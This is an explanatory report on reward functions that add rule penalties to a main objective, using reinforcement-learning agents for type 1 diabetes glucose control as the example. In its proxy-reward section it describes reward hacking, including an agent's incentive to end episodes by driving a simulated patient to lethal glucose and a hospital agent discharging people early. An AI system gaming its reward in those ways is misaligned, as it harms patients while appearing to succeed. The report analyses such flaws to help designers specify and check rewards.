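# Reward functions that add rule penalties to a main objective: how they are specified, gamed and checked, with blood glucose control as the example

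## Background: rewards, proxies and the task of controlling blood glucose

Reinforcement learning trains software, usually called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. A designer has to write the function that calculates the reward. This is easy for chess, where the function can simply reward winning. In medicine, the designer usually has one outcome in mind but also has several preferences about how the agent should achieve it. A common solution is a composite reward, which adds a main term for the outcome to rule terms that each give a penalty or a bonus when a stated condition holds.

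*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes this report's main example, an agent that advises a person with type 1 diabetes, hour by hour, to eat a snack, inject insulin or do nothing. The agent's reward combines a term that scores blood glucose with rules about meals, insulin, sleep, stability and repeated actions.

### Glucose, insulin and delay

People with type 1 diabetes have lost the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take insulin for life. Day to day, they control their glucose with insulin and with carbohydrate, which raises it.

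Food and insulin both take time to affect blood glucose. Glucose starts to respond 15 to 30 minutes after a meal. Injected rapid-acting insulin takes about as long to begin working, peaks after half an hour to three hours, and lasts three to seven hours depending on the product, according to the tables in *Impact of structure and formulation changes on the function of insulin products* (Yang, Shahinozzaman and colleagues, 2025). So a person who injects a bolus (a single dose of fast-acting insulin) for a high reading, then injects again an hour later because the reading is still high, has two doses working at once. Clinicians call this insulin stacking. Pumps guard against it by estimating how much of the last dose is still active. In an example from *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump*, a pump set to a four-hour duration counts 5 units of a 10-unit bolus as still active after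 two hours and subtracts them from any new correction. For hospital patients, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) recommends no correction dose within three hours of the last rapid-acting one. That interval is based on expert opinion and wasn't written for people at home, but doses can overlap in the same way there.

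Low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can cause harm faster than high glucose. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets the threshold for low glucose at 70 mg/dL. Below 54 mg/dL, the brain begins to run short of glucose and the person needs immediate treatment. A severe episode can cause seizure, coma or death. High glucose, above 180 mg/dL, does most of its harm over years by damaging the eyes, kidneys and nerves, although very high levels during an illness can also become an emergency.

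The field's standard score is time in range (TIR), the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For most adults, the association's goals are a TIR above 70 percent (nearly 17 hours a day), with less than 4 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL (just under an hour) and less than 1 percent below 54 mg/dL (about 14 minutes). Older adults have a looser TIR goal of above 50 percent and a tighter limit on lows, with less than 1 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL. *Paradigm Shifts in Diabetes Management* (2026), a review, reports that the association kept the general goals in its 2026 standards. Khamesian and colleagues judge their agent against the 70 percent and 4 percent goals but do not report time below 54 mg/dL separately.

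These percentages come from the continuous glucose monitor, a wearable sensor that gives a reading every few minutes. An automated insulin delivery system connects this sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm, which commonly adjusts the flow of insulin every five minutes. Nearly all current systems still need the wearer to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. Hybrid systems also generally need the wearer to start a matching dose before eating, according to *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes*. People forget, guess wrong or take insulin late. Khamesian and colleagues cite a figure of about 30 percent for the share of patients with automated systems who miss the clinical targets. GUIDE is meant to help with the tasks that these systems leave to the wearer.

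### One simulated day

GUIDE's agent makes 24 decisions in an episode, one an hour. The machinery in what follows is GUIDE's; the glucose figures are made up.

It is seven in the morning and glucose is 140 mg/dL. The agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation that covers the past six hours in five-minute steps. The seven features at each step are glucose, carbohydrate, bolus insulin, hour of the day, whether the person is asleep, time since the last meal, and time since the last bolus. Over 72 time points, that makes 504 numbers. None of them directly measures what is happening in the body, such as how much of the last meal is still in the gut, so the state includes a long history to compensate.

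The agent computes an *action* from the state. It scores three options (do nothing, eat a snack or inject insulin), takes the one with the highest score, and chooses an amount and a five-minute slot within the next hour. A snack can be 5 to 50 grams of carbohydrate, and a bolus can be 2 to 15 units of insulin. Suppose it picks a bolus of 4 units at ten past seven. A separate meal generator, not the agent, provides breakfast, lunch and dinner at random times within set windows. These meals average 65 grams of carbohydrate each.

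The simulator now calculates twelve glucose readings for the hour up to eight o'clock. Breakfast has raised the last one to 195. The reward function turns the readings, the state and the action into one number, the *reward* for that hour, and the agent receives its next state.

At eight the agent measures glucose at 195 and injects another 5 units. By ten glucose is down to 110 and the reward is high. At eleven, with both doses still working, glucose is 62 and the reward is sharply negative, three steps after the mistaken dose at eight.

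This is why the agent does not simply pick whatever earns most in the next hour. The *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ²³r₂₃

Here r₀ is the first hour's reward and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. GUIDE uses 0.98 for most of its training algorithms, so a reward in the last hour of the day counts 63 percent as much as the same reward in the first. Suppose an action loses 10 points now and gains 12 later. The gain outweighs the loss if it arrives after five hours, when it is discounted to 10.8 points, but not if it arrives after ten, when it is discounted to 9.8.

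How quickly a discount factor reduces the weight of later outcomes depends on the length of each step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to run an insulin pump with γ = 0.99 and a decision every five minutes. Their system discounts later outcomes faster per hour than GUIDE does, even though GUIDE's γ is lower, at 0.98. A glucose low five hours after a dose keeps about 55 percent of its weight in their system and 90 percent in GUIDE.

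### Where the simulated patient comes from

An untrained agent injects insulin at random, so it can't safely practise on a person. Most of the earlier work uses the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of physiological equations approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The equations describe how the liver produces glucose, the gut absorbs it and insulin from outside the body controls it. Fox and colleagues used an open-source version with 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

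GUIDE instead builds its simulator from patient records. Khamesian and colleagues had sensor, pump and meal data from 25 adults, all on automated insulin delivery. For each person, they trained a separate predictor on the earliest 80 percent of the record and used it as the simulator. They started the practice days from the remaining 20 percent. They chose this approach because virtual patients do not show the full variability of real people's behavior.

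A learned predictor does not guarantee that cause and effect are right. In a set of equations, more insulin lowers glucose because someone wrote them that way. A predictor learns only from patterns in the log, and people with diabetes seldom inject 10 units when their glucose is already low, so it has little data for predicting what happens when an agent in training does that. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that policies learned from medical records may recommend rare actions where the data give the least support. One of GUIDE's baselines, a policy that acted at random in the simulator, may reflect this problem. It still kept glucose in range 62 percent of the time and below 70 mg/dL about 6 percent of the time, which seems mild for unplanned doses of up to 15 units. Random snacks may have cancelled some of the insulin,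 or the predictor may understate the effect of a badly timed dose, but we cannot tell which from the averages.

Both research groups also simplify the person. GUIDE's simulated patient follows every recommendation exactly, at the minute the agent names.

### Why designers add terms

A reward function might, for example, penalize a second insulin dose within three hours of the last. A designer could have any of three reasons for adding this rule, and what counts as the rule working depends on the reason.

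The penalty might be there to speed up learning. In the day above, the return already counted the harm from the eight o'clock dose, because it included the low at eleven. An agent can learn from that, but it may need many simulated days to trace the low to the dose rather than to the small breakfast or the hour of the day. A penalty at eight o'clock gives it immediate feedback on the dose. This should help the agent find the policy it would have found anyway, only sooner. If adding the penalty changes which policy is best, it isn't working as intended.

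A rule might instead express a real preference. Two policies can produce the same glucose curve while one requires four more injections. A score computed from glucose alone can't distinguish them, but most patients could. Here the designer wants the penalty to change which policy is best, and its size determines how many minutes out of range one spared injection is worth. Zhao argues that the weights in a composite reward always embed such judgments about timing, severity and trade-offs, so researchers should make varying the weights a main part of their analysis. In Zhao's view, if small changes in the weights produce qualitatively different policies, the study has revealed a problem with its specification rather than a best policy.

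Finally, the designer might mean to forbid the second dose outright, and a sum of rewards and penalties is poorly suited to this. If the penalty is 50 and the extra dose adds 60 through better glucose readings, the return is higher with the dose. Raising the penalty to 500 works only until the dose adds more than 500 in some situation. For high-stakes care, Zhao advises that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away. Diabetes care has such exclusions. For example, the American Diabetes Association wants anyone who may have to help a person with low blood glucose to learn never to give insulin at that point.

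The formula looks the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell the purpose from it. Khamesian and colleagues describe their rule terms as clinically motivated considerations of timing, contextual safety and behavioural consistency, and do not classify them further.

### Proxy reward and true reward

A parent who wants a tidy room offers a child a coin for every toy put back in the box. The child fills the box, tips it out and starts again, and by bedtime has a pile of coins and a floor covered in toys.

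The coins are the *proxy reward*, which the learner trains on. The tidy room is the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer, or in medicine the patient, wants. The two nearly always differ somewhere, but often the difference doesn't matter. For example, GUIDE divides its whole reward by 1,000 before training to keep the numbers manageable, which doesn't change how policies rank. *Reward misspecification* is a difference that can change which behaviour is best. *Reward hacking*, or gaming, is getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true one, as the child did. Stricter definitions exist, but this one is enough to start with. Misspecification is a fault in the reward function from the moment it is written, but hacking happens only if the learner finds the fault, and some children would never think of tipping out the box.

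Medical rewards can also be gamed. Hospitals often measure length of stay, and Zhao notes that an agent rewarded for short stays can score well by discharging people too early. Fox and colleagues found a more extreme case in their work on glucose control. Their main reward term was a risk score with a minus sign in front, so every step brought a negative reward, and an episode ended early if glucose reached a level that no one could survive for long. The quickest way for an agent to stop losing points was therefore to drive the simulated patient to such a level. Fox and colleagues saw this from the formula and do not report an agent that did it. They added a penalty of 100,000 for any episode in which glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. When they later adapted trained agents to new patients, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward, which also removed the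 incentive because keeping the patient alive longer now earned more reward.

Time in range is itself a proxy rather than the true reward in diabetes. The evidence that lower glucose protects eyes, kidneys and nerves comes largely from trials that measured A1C, a blood test reflecting average glucose over two to three months. In the best-known trial in type 1 diabetes, intensive treatment cut the rates at which those complications developed and progressed by 50 to 76 percent. Time in range draws its support from this evidence because two retrospective studies found that it tracks A1C closely, with 70 percent in range matching an A1C of about 7 percent. It also leaves out much that matters to patients, such as being woken at night to eat. An agent could keep glucose in range all day by steadily alternating snacks and injections, and a score based on glucose alone would not penalize this.

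## The glucose term and the rule terms, written out

Khamesian and colleagues judge GUIDE's agent by time in range, but they train it on something else. Its reward for each hour is a sum of six numbers:

r = r_glucose + r_meal + r_insulin + r_sleep + r_stability + r_repetition

The first is the main term and the other five are rule terms. Khamesian and colleagues make every rule term action-dependent, meaning that it is a function of the agent's action as well as the state. Two patients with the same glucose readings all morning can therefore produce different rewards if one of them injected twice. The glucose term is the same for both, because an action affects it only by changing later glucose.

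Khamesian and colleagues publish the full glucose term, including every constant, so a reader can calculate it. They only outline the rule terms, and the reader has to guess at much of the detail.

### The glucose score

Each glucose reading g, in mg/dL, gets a score from one of three formulas:

- below 70: −7 × (70 − g)
- from 70 to 180: 100 × (1 − |g − 125| / 55)
- above 180: −2 × (g − 180)

The score peaks at 100 when glucose is 125, the midpoint of the target range, and falls to zero at both ends. It is negative outside the range. The glucose term is the sum of the scores for the hour's twelve readings.

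| Steady glucose (mg/dL) | Score per reading | Score per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −70 | −840 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 125 | 100 | +1,200 |
| 150 | 54.5 | about +655 |
| 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −40 | −480 |
| 250 | −140 | −1,680 |

Glucose seldom holds steady. In the simulated day described earlier, breakfast raised it from 140 to 195 between seven and eight o'clock. If it rose at a constant rate, the first eight readings add about 282 points and the last four subtract 65. The total for the hour is about +217, even though glucose ended above the range.

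A glucose shift of 1 mg/dL that lasts an hour changes the score by 84 points below 70, about 22 points between 70 and 180, and 24 points above 180. Because the last two figures are nearly equal, the score is close to a straight line from 125 upward, with almost no change in slope at 180.

Time in range, by contrast, depends only on whether glucose is inside the range. Two hours at a steady 170 are entirely in range and score 436 on GUIDE's main term. One hour at 125 followed by one at 200 is in range only half the time but scores 720. Preferring the second pattern isn't obviously wrong, because its average glucose is lower. But a policy can then gain on GUIDE's main term while losing time in range, the measure by which Khamesian and colleagues judge it.

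The slope is steeper on the low side because low glucose is more dangerous. Khamesian and colleagues took the two slopes from earlier work on a loss function designed to make their glucose predictor more accurate at low and high glucose. That loss function penalizes forecast errors, so its 7 to 2 ratio may not suit a reward, which penalizes bad hours for the patient. With these slopes, the reward penalizes an hour at 60 exactly as much as an hour at 215.

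### Other shapes for the same term

Other researchers have set that exchange rate very differently. The risk score that Fox and colleagues used as a negative reward is the Magni function:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Here b is glucose and ln is the natural logarithm. The risk is zero near 139 mg/dL and rises on both sides, more steeply toward low glucose. The Magni function gives readings of 70 and 280 the same risk, 25, while GUIDE's score is the same at 70 and 180. A reading of 60 is as bad as one of about 329 under the Magni function, compared with 215 in GUIDE. The formula Fox and colleagues print has a slightly different first constant and a bracket in another place, and it gives a risk of about 553 at 70 mg/dL. The version above reproduces the values they state.

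The simplest alternative gives 1 point for a reading in range and 0 for any other, so an agent that maximises it maximises time in range. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a reward of 1 point between 90 and 140 mg/dL and 0.1 in the rest of the range. The reward drops to about −0.4 just above 180 and −0.6 just below 70, then slopes down to −1 as readings move further out of range. This function gives a reading of 60 the same reward as a reading of 240.

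In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) trained agents on records from people who wore a commercial insulin system. They found the flat reward too uninformative at high glucose, and some of the resulting agents could not bring glucose down after meals. This makes sense, since the flat reward gives an agent nothing for lowering glucose from 300 to 220 mg/dL.

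*Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* compared nine reward functions on one simulated patient, with an agent that could adjust or stop the flow of insulin but could not recommend food. The flat reward produced more time below 72 mg/dL than any of the other eight in both meal-dosing set-ups. In the set-up with larger meal doses, glucose was in range 92.0 percent of the time and low 4.9 percent of the time under the flat reward, compared with 87.8 percent and 0.1 percent under a reward with heavy penalties for lows. A flat reward given only between 98 and 118 mg/dL also produced far fewer lows than the ordinary flat reward, probably because an agent that aims for a narrow band stays further from the low threshold.

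Results for the Magni function are mixed. Fox and colleagues also tried rewards based on time in range and distance from a target, and preferred Magni because it led to less hypoglycaemia. But when Beolet and colleagues added up candidate rewards over real patient-days, Magni was one of the two that tracked time in range and time below range least closely. In the nine-function comparison, training with a related risk function left the patient's glucose too low 3.8 percent of the time in the set-up with smaller meal doses, compared with 2.4 percent under a standard insulin regimen with no learning. The studies used different patients, simulators and training algorithms, so they don't settle which reward shape is best. They do show that the choice changes what an agent does, even before anyone adds a rule.

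### The form of a rule

All the rules in GUIDE share one formula:

value of the rule = clip(α × f, L, U)

The function f measures something about the state and the action, such as the time since the last meal. The coefficient α (alpha) converts the measurement into points. Clipping then limits the result to the range between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Khamesian and colleagues include clipping to prevent exploitation of the reward and to keep training numerically stable. A rule adds points only when its condition, or trigger, holds. Each rule term is the sum of the points from the rules in its group.

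For example, an invented rule could penalize a second bolus within three hours of the last. An injection triggers it, f is the number of minutes since the last bolus minus 180, α is 2, and the bounds are −300 and 0. An injection 170 minutes after the last bolus gives 2 × (−10), a penalty of 20 points. At 60 minutes the penalty is 240. At 20 minutes the product is −320, and clipping reduces the penalty to 300. At four hours the product is +120, which the upper bound reduces to 0.

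Changing the bounds or units in this rule, even with α fixed at 2, can change the size of the penalty or turn it into a reward. If U were 100 instead of 0, the injection at four hours would earn 100 points, so a rule against hurried injections would also reward well-spaced ones. If f counted hours, the penalty for an injection after one hour would be 4 points instead of 240. If L were −50, every injection in the first two and a half hours would receive the same penalty, so the agent would have no reason to wait two hours rather than one.

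The coefficients are nevertheless most of what Khamesian and colleagues publish about their rules:

| Rule term | When it applies | What it takes into account | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | the agent chooses to eat | glucose, timing | 5–200 |
| Insulin | the agent chooses to inject | glucose level, glucose trend, recent meals | 10–2,000 |
| Sleep | "sleep-mode behavior" | not stated | 50–100 |
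| Stability | glucose is in a safe range | not stated | 50 |
| Repetition | repeated eating or injecting | not stated | 1,000 |

The paper doesn't give the function f or the bounds L and U for any rule, so a reader who wants to reproduce the reward has to look for them in the public code repository it names. The coefficients in the table are all positive, so the minus sign of a penalty must come from f. Khamesian and colleagues write that the coefficients keep the glucose objective dominant, but a coefficient of 1,000 could mean a penalty of 1,000 points or of 10, depending on f and the bounds.

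### The five groups of rules

**Meals.** Khamesian and colleagues describe one meal rule, which penalises eating soon after the previous meal. Here f is the time since that meal, and the penalty applies when f falls below a threshold. They do not give the threshold.

If f is the elapsed time with a minus sign, the rule works backwards below the threshold, because it penalizes a snack five minutes after lunch less than one an hour after lunch. The wording allows that reading, but it also allows f to be the shortfall from the threshold, which is presumably what the designers meant. The invented bolus rule uses the shortfall, so its penalty is largest right after the last dose.

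The other meal rules depend on glucose, but the paper gives neither the thresholds nor the amounts. The rules presumably favour a snack when glucose is low and penalise one when it is high. The coefficients range from 5 to 200, which suggests several rules with different weights.

The insulin rules have the widest range of coefficients of any group, with the largest 200 times the smallest. They use the glucose level, its direction, and recent meals. An injection just after lunch, when glucose is 220 and rising, should therefore score better than one given when glucose is 100 and falling.

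A rule against insulin stacking would need the time since the last injection, which the description of the insulin group does not mention. The agent's state contains that time, and Khamesian and colleagues list it among the quantities that rules in general may use. So the insulin group may contain a stacking rule that the summary omits, or the repetition term may have to discourage stacking.

**Sleep.** GUIDE cannot recommend sleep, which Khamesian and colleagues leave to future work. Sleep appears only as an indicator in the state. The patients' insulin pumps recorded when sleep mode was on, and the simulation updates the indicator according to the clock.

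A sleep rule can therefore only reward or penalize what the agent does while the person is asleep, such as recommending a snack at three in the morning. A bonus for sleep itself would be pointless because no action can change how long the person sleeps, so every policy would collect the same bonus. Khamesian and colleagues do not state which actions their sleep rules cover, or whether the rules make an exception for dangerously low glucose, when waking someone to eat is right.

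The stability term has a coefficient of 50 and promotes stable glucose within safe ranges. It could penalise the change from one reading to the next, or reward the agent for not intervening when glucose is already in a safe range.

The glucose term already discourages some swings. Glucose that alternates between 100 and 150 scores an average of 54.5 per reading, while glucose that stays at 125 scores 100. But swings that stay on one side of 125 and inside the range score the same as steady glucose at their average, because the score is a straight line there. For example, alternating between 130 and 170 earns the same as a steady 150. A penalty on change would discourage these swings directly, while a reward for inaction would do so only indirectly.

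**Repetition.** The last term discourages repeating any action other than doing nothing. Its coefficient, 1,000, is the largest number in the list except for the top of the insulin range.

The paper doesn't define a repeated action. Two snacks in consecutive hours surely count. A snack followed by an injection might also count, since both are actions, and so might two injections separated by an hour of no action. The definition matters because repeating an action is sometimes good care. A person who eats 10 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose of 58 and is still at 60 an hour later should eat again. Whether the second snack lowers or raises the total reward depends on f, the bounds, and how much the meal rules add for eating at low glucose.

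The action format adds a smaller uncertainty. The agent's output always includes amounts for both carbohydrate and insulin, whichever action it chooses. A rule that used the insulin amount without checking that the agent had chosen to inject would penalize it for insulin that was not injected.

### A reward with its formulas published

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes agents with a similar task and gives each reward term with its numbers in an appendix. The agents recommend boluses and meals to simulated patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes and make a decision every five minutes.

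The main term compares two forecasts from a simplified model, one with the recommended action and one with no action. Each forecast covers the next two hours of glucose in 24 steps, and each predicted value gets a risk score. For steady glucose, the score rises by 3 for every 20 mg/dL below 70 and by 1 for every 50 mg/dL above 180, and it rises more steeply below 54 and above 250. The score is also higher when glucose is rising from an already high level or falling fast. The reward is the total score without the action minus the total score with it.

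Suppose glucose is 200 and would stay there without a bolus. The main term then subtracts 0.4 per step, or 9.6 over two hours. A bolus that gradually brings glucose into range for the second hour reduces that total by at least 4.8.

The agent thus gets credit for the difference its action makes, and no blame for a meal whose effects it could not have prevented. But if it does nothing, the two forecasts are identical and the main term is zero, however high glucose is. This helps to explain one of the six smaller terms, a penalty for inaction at high glucose:

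| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| In-range bonus | +0.2 at 90–140 mg/dL, +0.1 in the rest of 70–180, only for a step with no bolus, meal or exercise |
| Friction | −0.005 per unit of insulin, −0.001 per gram of carbohydrate, −0.005 for each bolus or meal; when injecting, also −0.03 per unit of active insulin above 3.5 |
| Daily pacing | −0.001 × the square of the number of boluses above 5τ + 1, and the same for meals above 3τ + 1, where τ is the fraction of the day that has passed |
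| Bolus spacing | −0.01 for a bolus less than 30 minutes after the last |
| Inaction | −0.005 per mg/dL above 180, for a step with no action |
| Daily caps | −0.1 × the square of the number of boluses above 8, and the same for meals above 7 |

The 4-unit bolus that earned at least 4.8 points loses 0.025 to friction if active insulin is below 3.5 units, so friction will not discourage it. When glucose is steady at 120, both forecasts will often score zero, and the small terms determine what the agent does. The same bolus then loses 0.025 to friction, and the agent also gives up the 0.2 bonus by acting. Losing the bonus is eight times as strong a deterrent as friction, the term that Kwon and colleagues designed to discourage unnecessary treatment.

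Two of the rules can conflict. If glucose is 250 twenty minutes after a correction dose, the rules penalize the agent 0.35 for each step in which it does nothing, but only 0.01 for giving another bolus so soon. On those two terms alone, the agent should inject again, which is insulin stacking. The penalty for injecting while earlier insulin is still active discourages this, as does the main term if the forecast shows the second dose pushing glucose too low.

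The pacing formula has no condition that the agent must be acting, so as written it penalizes an early bolus again at every step until the allowance catches up. At noon τ is 0.5, so the allowance is 3.5 boluses. A fifth bolus exceeds it by 1.5, and the penalty at that step is only 0.00225. By the time the allowance reaches five, shortly after seven in the evening, the penalties total about 0.065, nearly thirty times the first one.

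Kwon and colleagues also subtract 2 points for each remaining step when an episode ends early because glucose has fallen below 10 or risen above 600 mg/dL. This addresses the incentive Fox and colleagues noticed to end an episode to stop losing points. The inaction penalty reaches 2 points per step only at 580 mg/dL, so at nearly all glucose levels the agent loses fewer points by taking that penalty at each step than by ending the episode.

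### Requested and executed actions

Even this appendix leaves some rules ambiguous, because the simulator does not carry out every action the agent recommends. It blocks a bolus when glucose is below 70 and usually blocks a meal when glucose is above 200. It also enforces a 60-minute wait between boluses and ignores requests beyond 8 boluses or 7 meals a day.

The simulator enforces a 60-minute wait between boluses, but the spacing rule penalizes two boluses within 30 minutes. The rule can therefore never apply if it counts boluses that the patient receives. If it counts the agent's requests instead, it penalizes only requests that the simulator would have refused anyway. The penalties for exceeding the daily caps have the same problem, since the simulator never carries out a ninth bolus. Kwon and colleagues describe the counts that the agent observes as counts of executed actions, but do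 not say whether the penalties use the same counts. It is also unclear whether a refused bolus counts as an action under the inaction rule.

The friction term penalizes active insulin above 3.5 units, counting both bolus insulin and the steady background (basal) supply. But the active-insulin figure among the agent's 14 observations deliberately leaves out the basal supply, so two situations that look identical to the agent can have different penalties. The agent may still learn a rough average, but it can't learn exactly where the penalty starts.

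The paper's main text and appendix also differ on where the penalties for frequent treatment belong. The agents have a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a limit. The main text adds the penalties to the cost, while the appendix subtracts them from the reward. An agent can always trade a penalty in the reward against better glucose. A penalty in the cost counts towards the limit instead, and its effect changes once the total is close to that limit.

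### What a complete rule has to state

The invented rule about second boluses can serve as a test. "Penalise a second bolus within three hours" is how a designer might put it in conversation. A version that two programmers would turn into the same code is longer:

*When the patient receives a bolus that the agent recommended, less than 180 minutes after the last bolus from any source, the reward for that hour falls once by 2 points for each minute short of 180, to a maximum of 300 points.*

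This sentence specifies the trigger and its threshold, the measured quantity and its unit, the coefficient, the sign and the bounds. It also specifies that only executed boluses count and that the penalty applies once rather than at every step, which readers had to work out from the pacing formula of Kwon and colleagues. The specification should also state any scaling applied afterwards and whether other rules apply to the same action. If a rule about repetition also penalises the second bolus, the total penalty is the sum of the two.

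The word "receives" means that the rule measures time up to the injection, not the decision. The difference matters in GUIDE, whose agent decides on the hour but can schedule the action up to 55 minutes later. If the last bolus was at 7:10 and at 10:00 the agent recommends another for 10:55, 170 minutes have passed at the decision and 225 at the injection. The rule would subtract 20 points only if it measured time at the decision. Khamesian and colleagues' formula permits both readings, because their rules depend on the state and the action, and the action includes the time slot.

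One or two worked values would also help, because formulas get misprinted. Readers can tell that the Magni function is misprinted in the paper by Fox and colleagues only because the paper also states that the risk at 70 and 280 is 25. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* omits the minus sign from its reward based on distance from the target, so the printed formula rewards the agent more the further glucose strays. The results show that the agent did not drive glucose away from the target, so the code must have differed from the printed formula. GUIDE gives no worked values for its rule terms, so readers can't check those formulas in this way.

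The last thing to settle is the source of each event, which is hardest to do for meals. GUIDE's meal generator serves breakfast, lunch and dinner by issuing an "eat" action, the same kind of action the agent issues for a snack. The state holds a single carbohydrate record and a single time since the last meal, and it doesn't record whether the generator or the agent issued the action.

Suppose the generator schedules breakfast at 8:05, and at 9:00 glucose is 75 and falling because the patient took too much insulin with the meal. If the rule against eating soon after a meal counts every meal, it penalizes the agent for recommending a snack now, even though the agent did not choose the breakfast. There is no penalty if the rule counts only the agent's own snacks. Breakfast should count if the rule is meant to keep food from accumulating in the gut, since the gut treats all carbohydrate alike,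 but not if the rule is meant to spare the patient frequent recommendations.

This choice matters more for the repetition rule. A bolus with a meal is ordinary diabetes care, but if the generator's breakfast counts as an action, the insulin that covers it could count as a repeat. With three main meals a day, the agent could be penalized three times a day for normal treatment. If the program also passes the generator's "eat" action to the reward function as the agent's own, the meal rules will score the agent for those meals as well.

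Kwon and colleagues also include scheduled meals, and their pacing rule allows four meals without a penalty by the end of the day. A patient with three scheduled meals can have one snack within that limit if scheduled meals count toward it, or four snacks if they do not.

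## How the terms add up over a day

Khamesian and colleagues write that GUIDE's coefficients preserve "the dominance of the glycemic objective", but they don't define dominance or report a test of it. It could mean that the glucose term has the largest coefficient, makes up the largest share of the return, or has the most effect on decisions. The glucose term can dominate in one of these senses but not in another.

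### Three senses of dominance

Comparing the terms' coefficients reveals very little, because each one multiplies a quantity with its own unit. The glucose term's constants are 7, 2 and 100, while the repetition rule has 1,000 and the insulin rules go up to 2,000, but these numbers are not on a common scale. In Kwon and colleagues' reward, for example, the same coefficient of 0.005 appears in two penalties. For doing nothing, it multiplies the mg/dL above 180, so it subtracts 0.5 points at a glucose of 280 mg/dL. For the act of giving a bolus, it subtracts only 0.005 points.

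Terms also differ in how often they count. The glucose term scores every reading, and one dose affects the readings for several hours. A GUIDE rule applies only when triggered, and clipping limits its contribution.

The second sense is share of return, meaning which term supplies most of the points over a day. GUIDE's glucose term looks strong by this measure. A day at a steady 150 mg/dL earns about 12,600 points after discounting, and two penalties of 1,000 would come to less than a sixth of that. But a term with a small share can still change what the agent does, because the agent chooses between actions by the difference in their returns, and it may get much of the glucose return whatever it does. Suppose one action leads to a glucose return of 12,600 and a penalty of 200, and another leads to a glucose return of 12,500 and no penalty. The agent takes the second action because of the penalty,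 which is under 2 percent of the total.

Kwon and colleagues plotted average reward against time in range for each of their training runs and found a clear upward trend, which they take as confirmation that the reward promotes good control. The trend is reassuring about whole policies, but it would also appear if the small terms determined every decision at a glucose of 120, because those decisions barely affect average reward or time in range.

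The effect on decisions matters most to a patient. By that measure, the glucose term dominates if the agent would nearly always do the same thing without the rule terms. A rule that never changes a decision has no use, except perhaps to speed up training, so the glucose term shouldn't dominate completely. The designer wants the rules to change a decision only when this gives up little glucose benefit.

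### When a penalty stops an action

Suppose an action triggers a penalty of p points, and compare it with doing nothing. Let g₀ be the extra glucose score the action brings in the first hour, g₁ in the second, and so on. The penalty stops the action when

p > g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …

The agent pays the penalty at once and collects the glucose gain over the following hours, at a discount.

To apply this condition to GUIDE, we need the size of a penalty, which the paper doesn't give. We assume a penalty of 1,000 points for repeating an action. This is a guess based on the coefficient, and the real penalty could be much smaller or larger. The table shows how long a change in glucose would have to last to offset this penalty if the benefit began immediately.

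| Change in glucose (mg/dL) | Gain per hour | Whole hours needed to outweigh 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 200 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 200 to 150 | 1,135 | 1 |
| 150 to 125 | 545 | 2 |
| 140 to 125 | 327 | 4 |
| 65 to 75 | 529 | 2 |
| 55 to 75 | 1,369 | 1 |

A second bolus that lowers glucose from 200 to 150 for one hour therefore still increases the total reward after the penalty. One that lowers it from 150 to 125 has to do so for two hours. This is roughly what a designer would want, since the rule discourages small adjustments but allows larger corrections.

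Delay reduces the gain only a little. If the hour at 150 instead of 200 comes six hours after the injection, the gain is worth 1,005 points and still outweighs the penalty, but after seven hours it falls to 985 and no longer does. The gain from two hours at 125 instead of 150 outweighs the penalty if those hours start three hours after the injection, but not if they start four hours after.

The low end of the table is more worrying. If glucose is still 65 after a snack, and a second snack would raise it to 75 for an hour with no later effect, the gain is 529 points. That is less than the assumed charge, so the second snack would lower the total reward. It would raise the total if glucose would otherwise have dropped to 55, or if the meal rules added more than 471 points.

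The comparison with doing nothing can also mislead, because the agent can act later. If the repetition rule applies only to actions in consecutive hours, its penalty postpones treatment more often than it prevents it. Suppose a bolus would hold glucose at 125 instead of 150 for the rest of the day. Compared with never injecting, the benefit easily exceeds a penalty of 1,000 points. But waiting one hour avoids the penalty and loses only one hour of benefit, 545 points, so the agent waits. If the bolus would instead lower glucose from 200 to 150, waiting loses 1,135 points, which is more than the penalty, so the agent injects at once.

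An action can also lead to later rule penalties, for example by making the next hour's action count as a repeat. In the full condition, p is therefore the difference in discounted rule points between the two actions over the rest of the day, assuming the agent acts optimally after each.

GUIDE's return stops after 24 hours, so only the next twelve glucose readings count for the last decision. To offset a 1,000-point penalty, a bolus at high glucose would have to lower those readings by an average of 42 mg/dL, but the insulin has barely begun to work in that hour. Near the end of an episode, the same penalty would therefore prevent nearly every repeated bolus, including ones the agent would have given in the same situation at noon.

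### A limit on what the rules can cost

The decision condition applies to one action at a time. There is also a limit on how much the rules can reduce the glucose return over a whole episode, which can be proved in a few lines.

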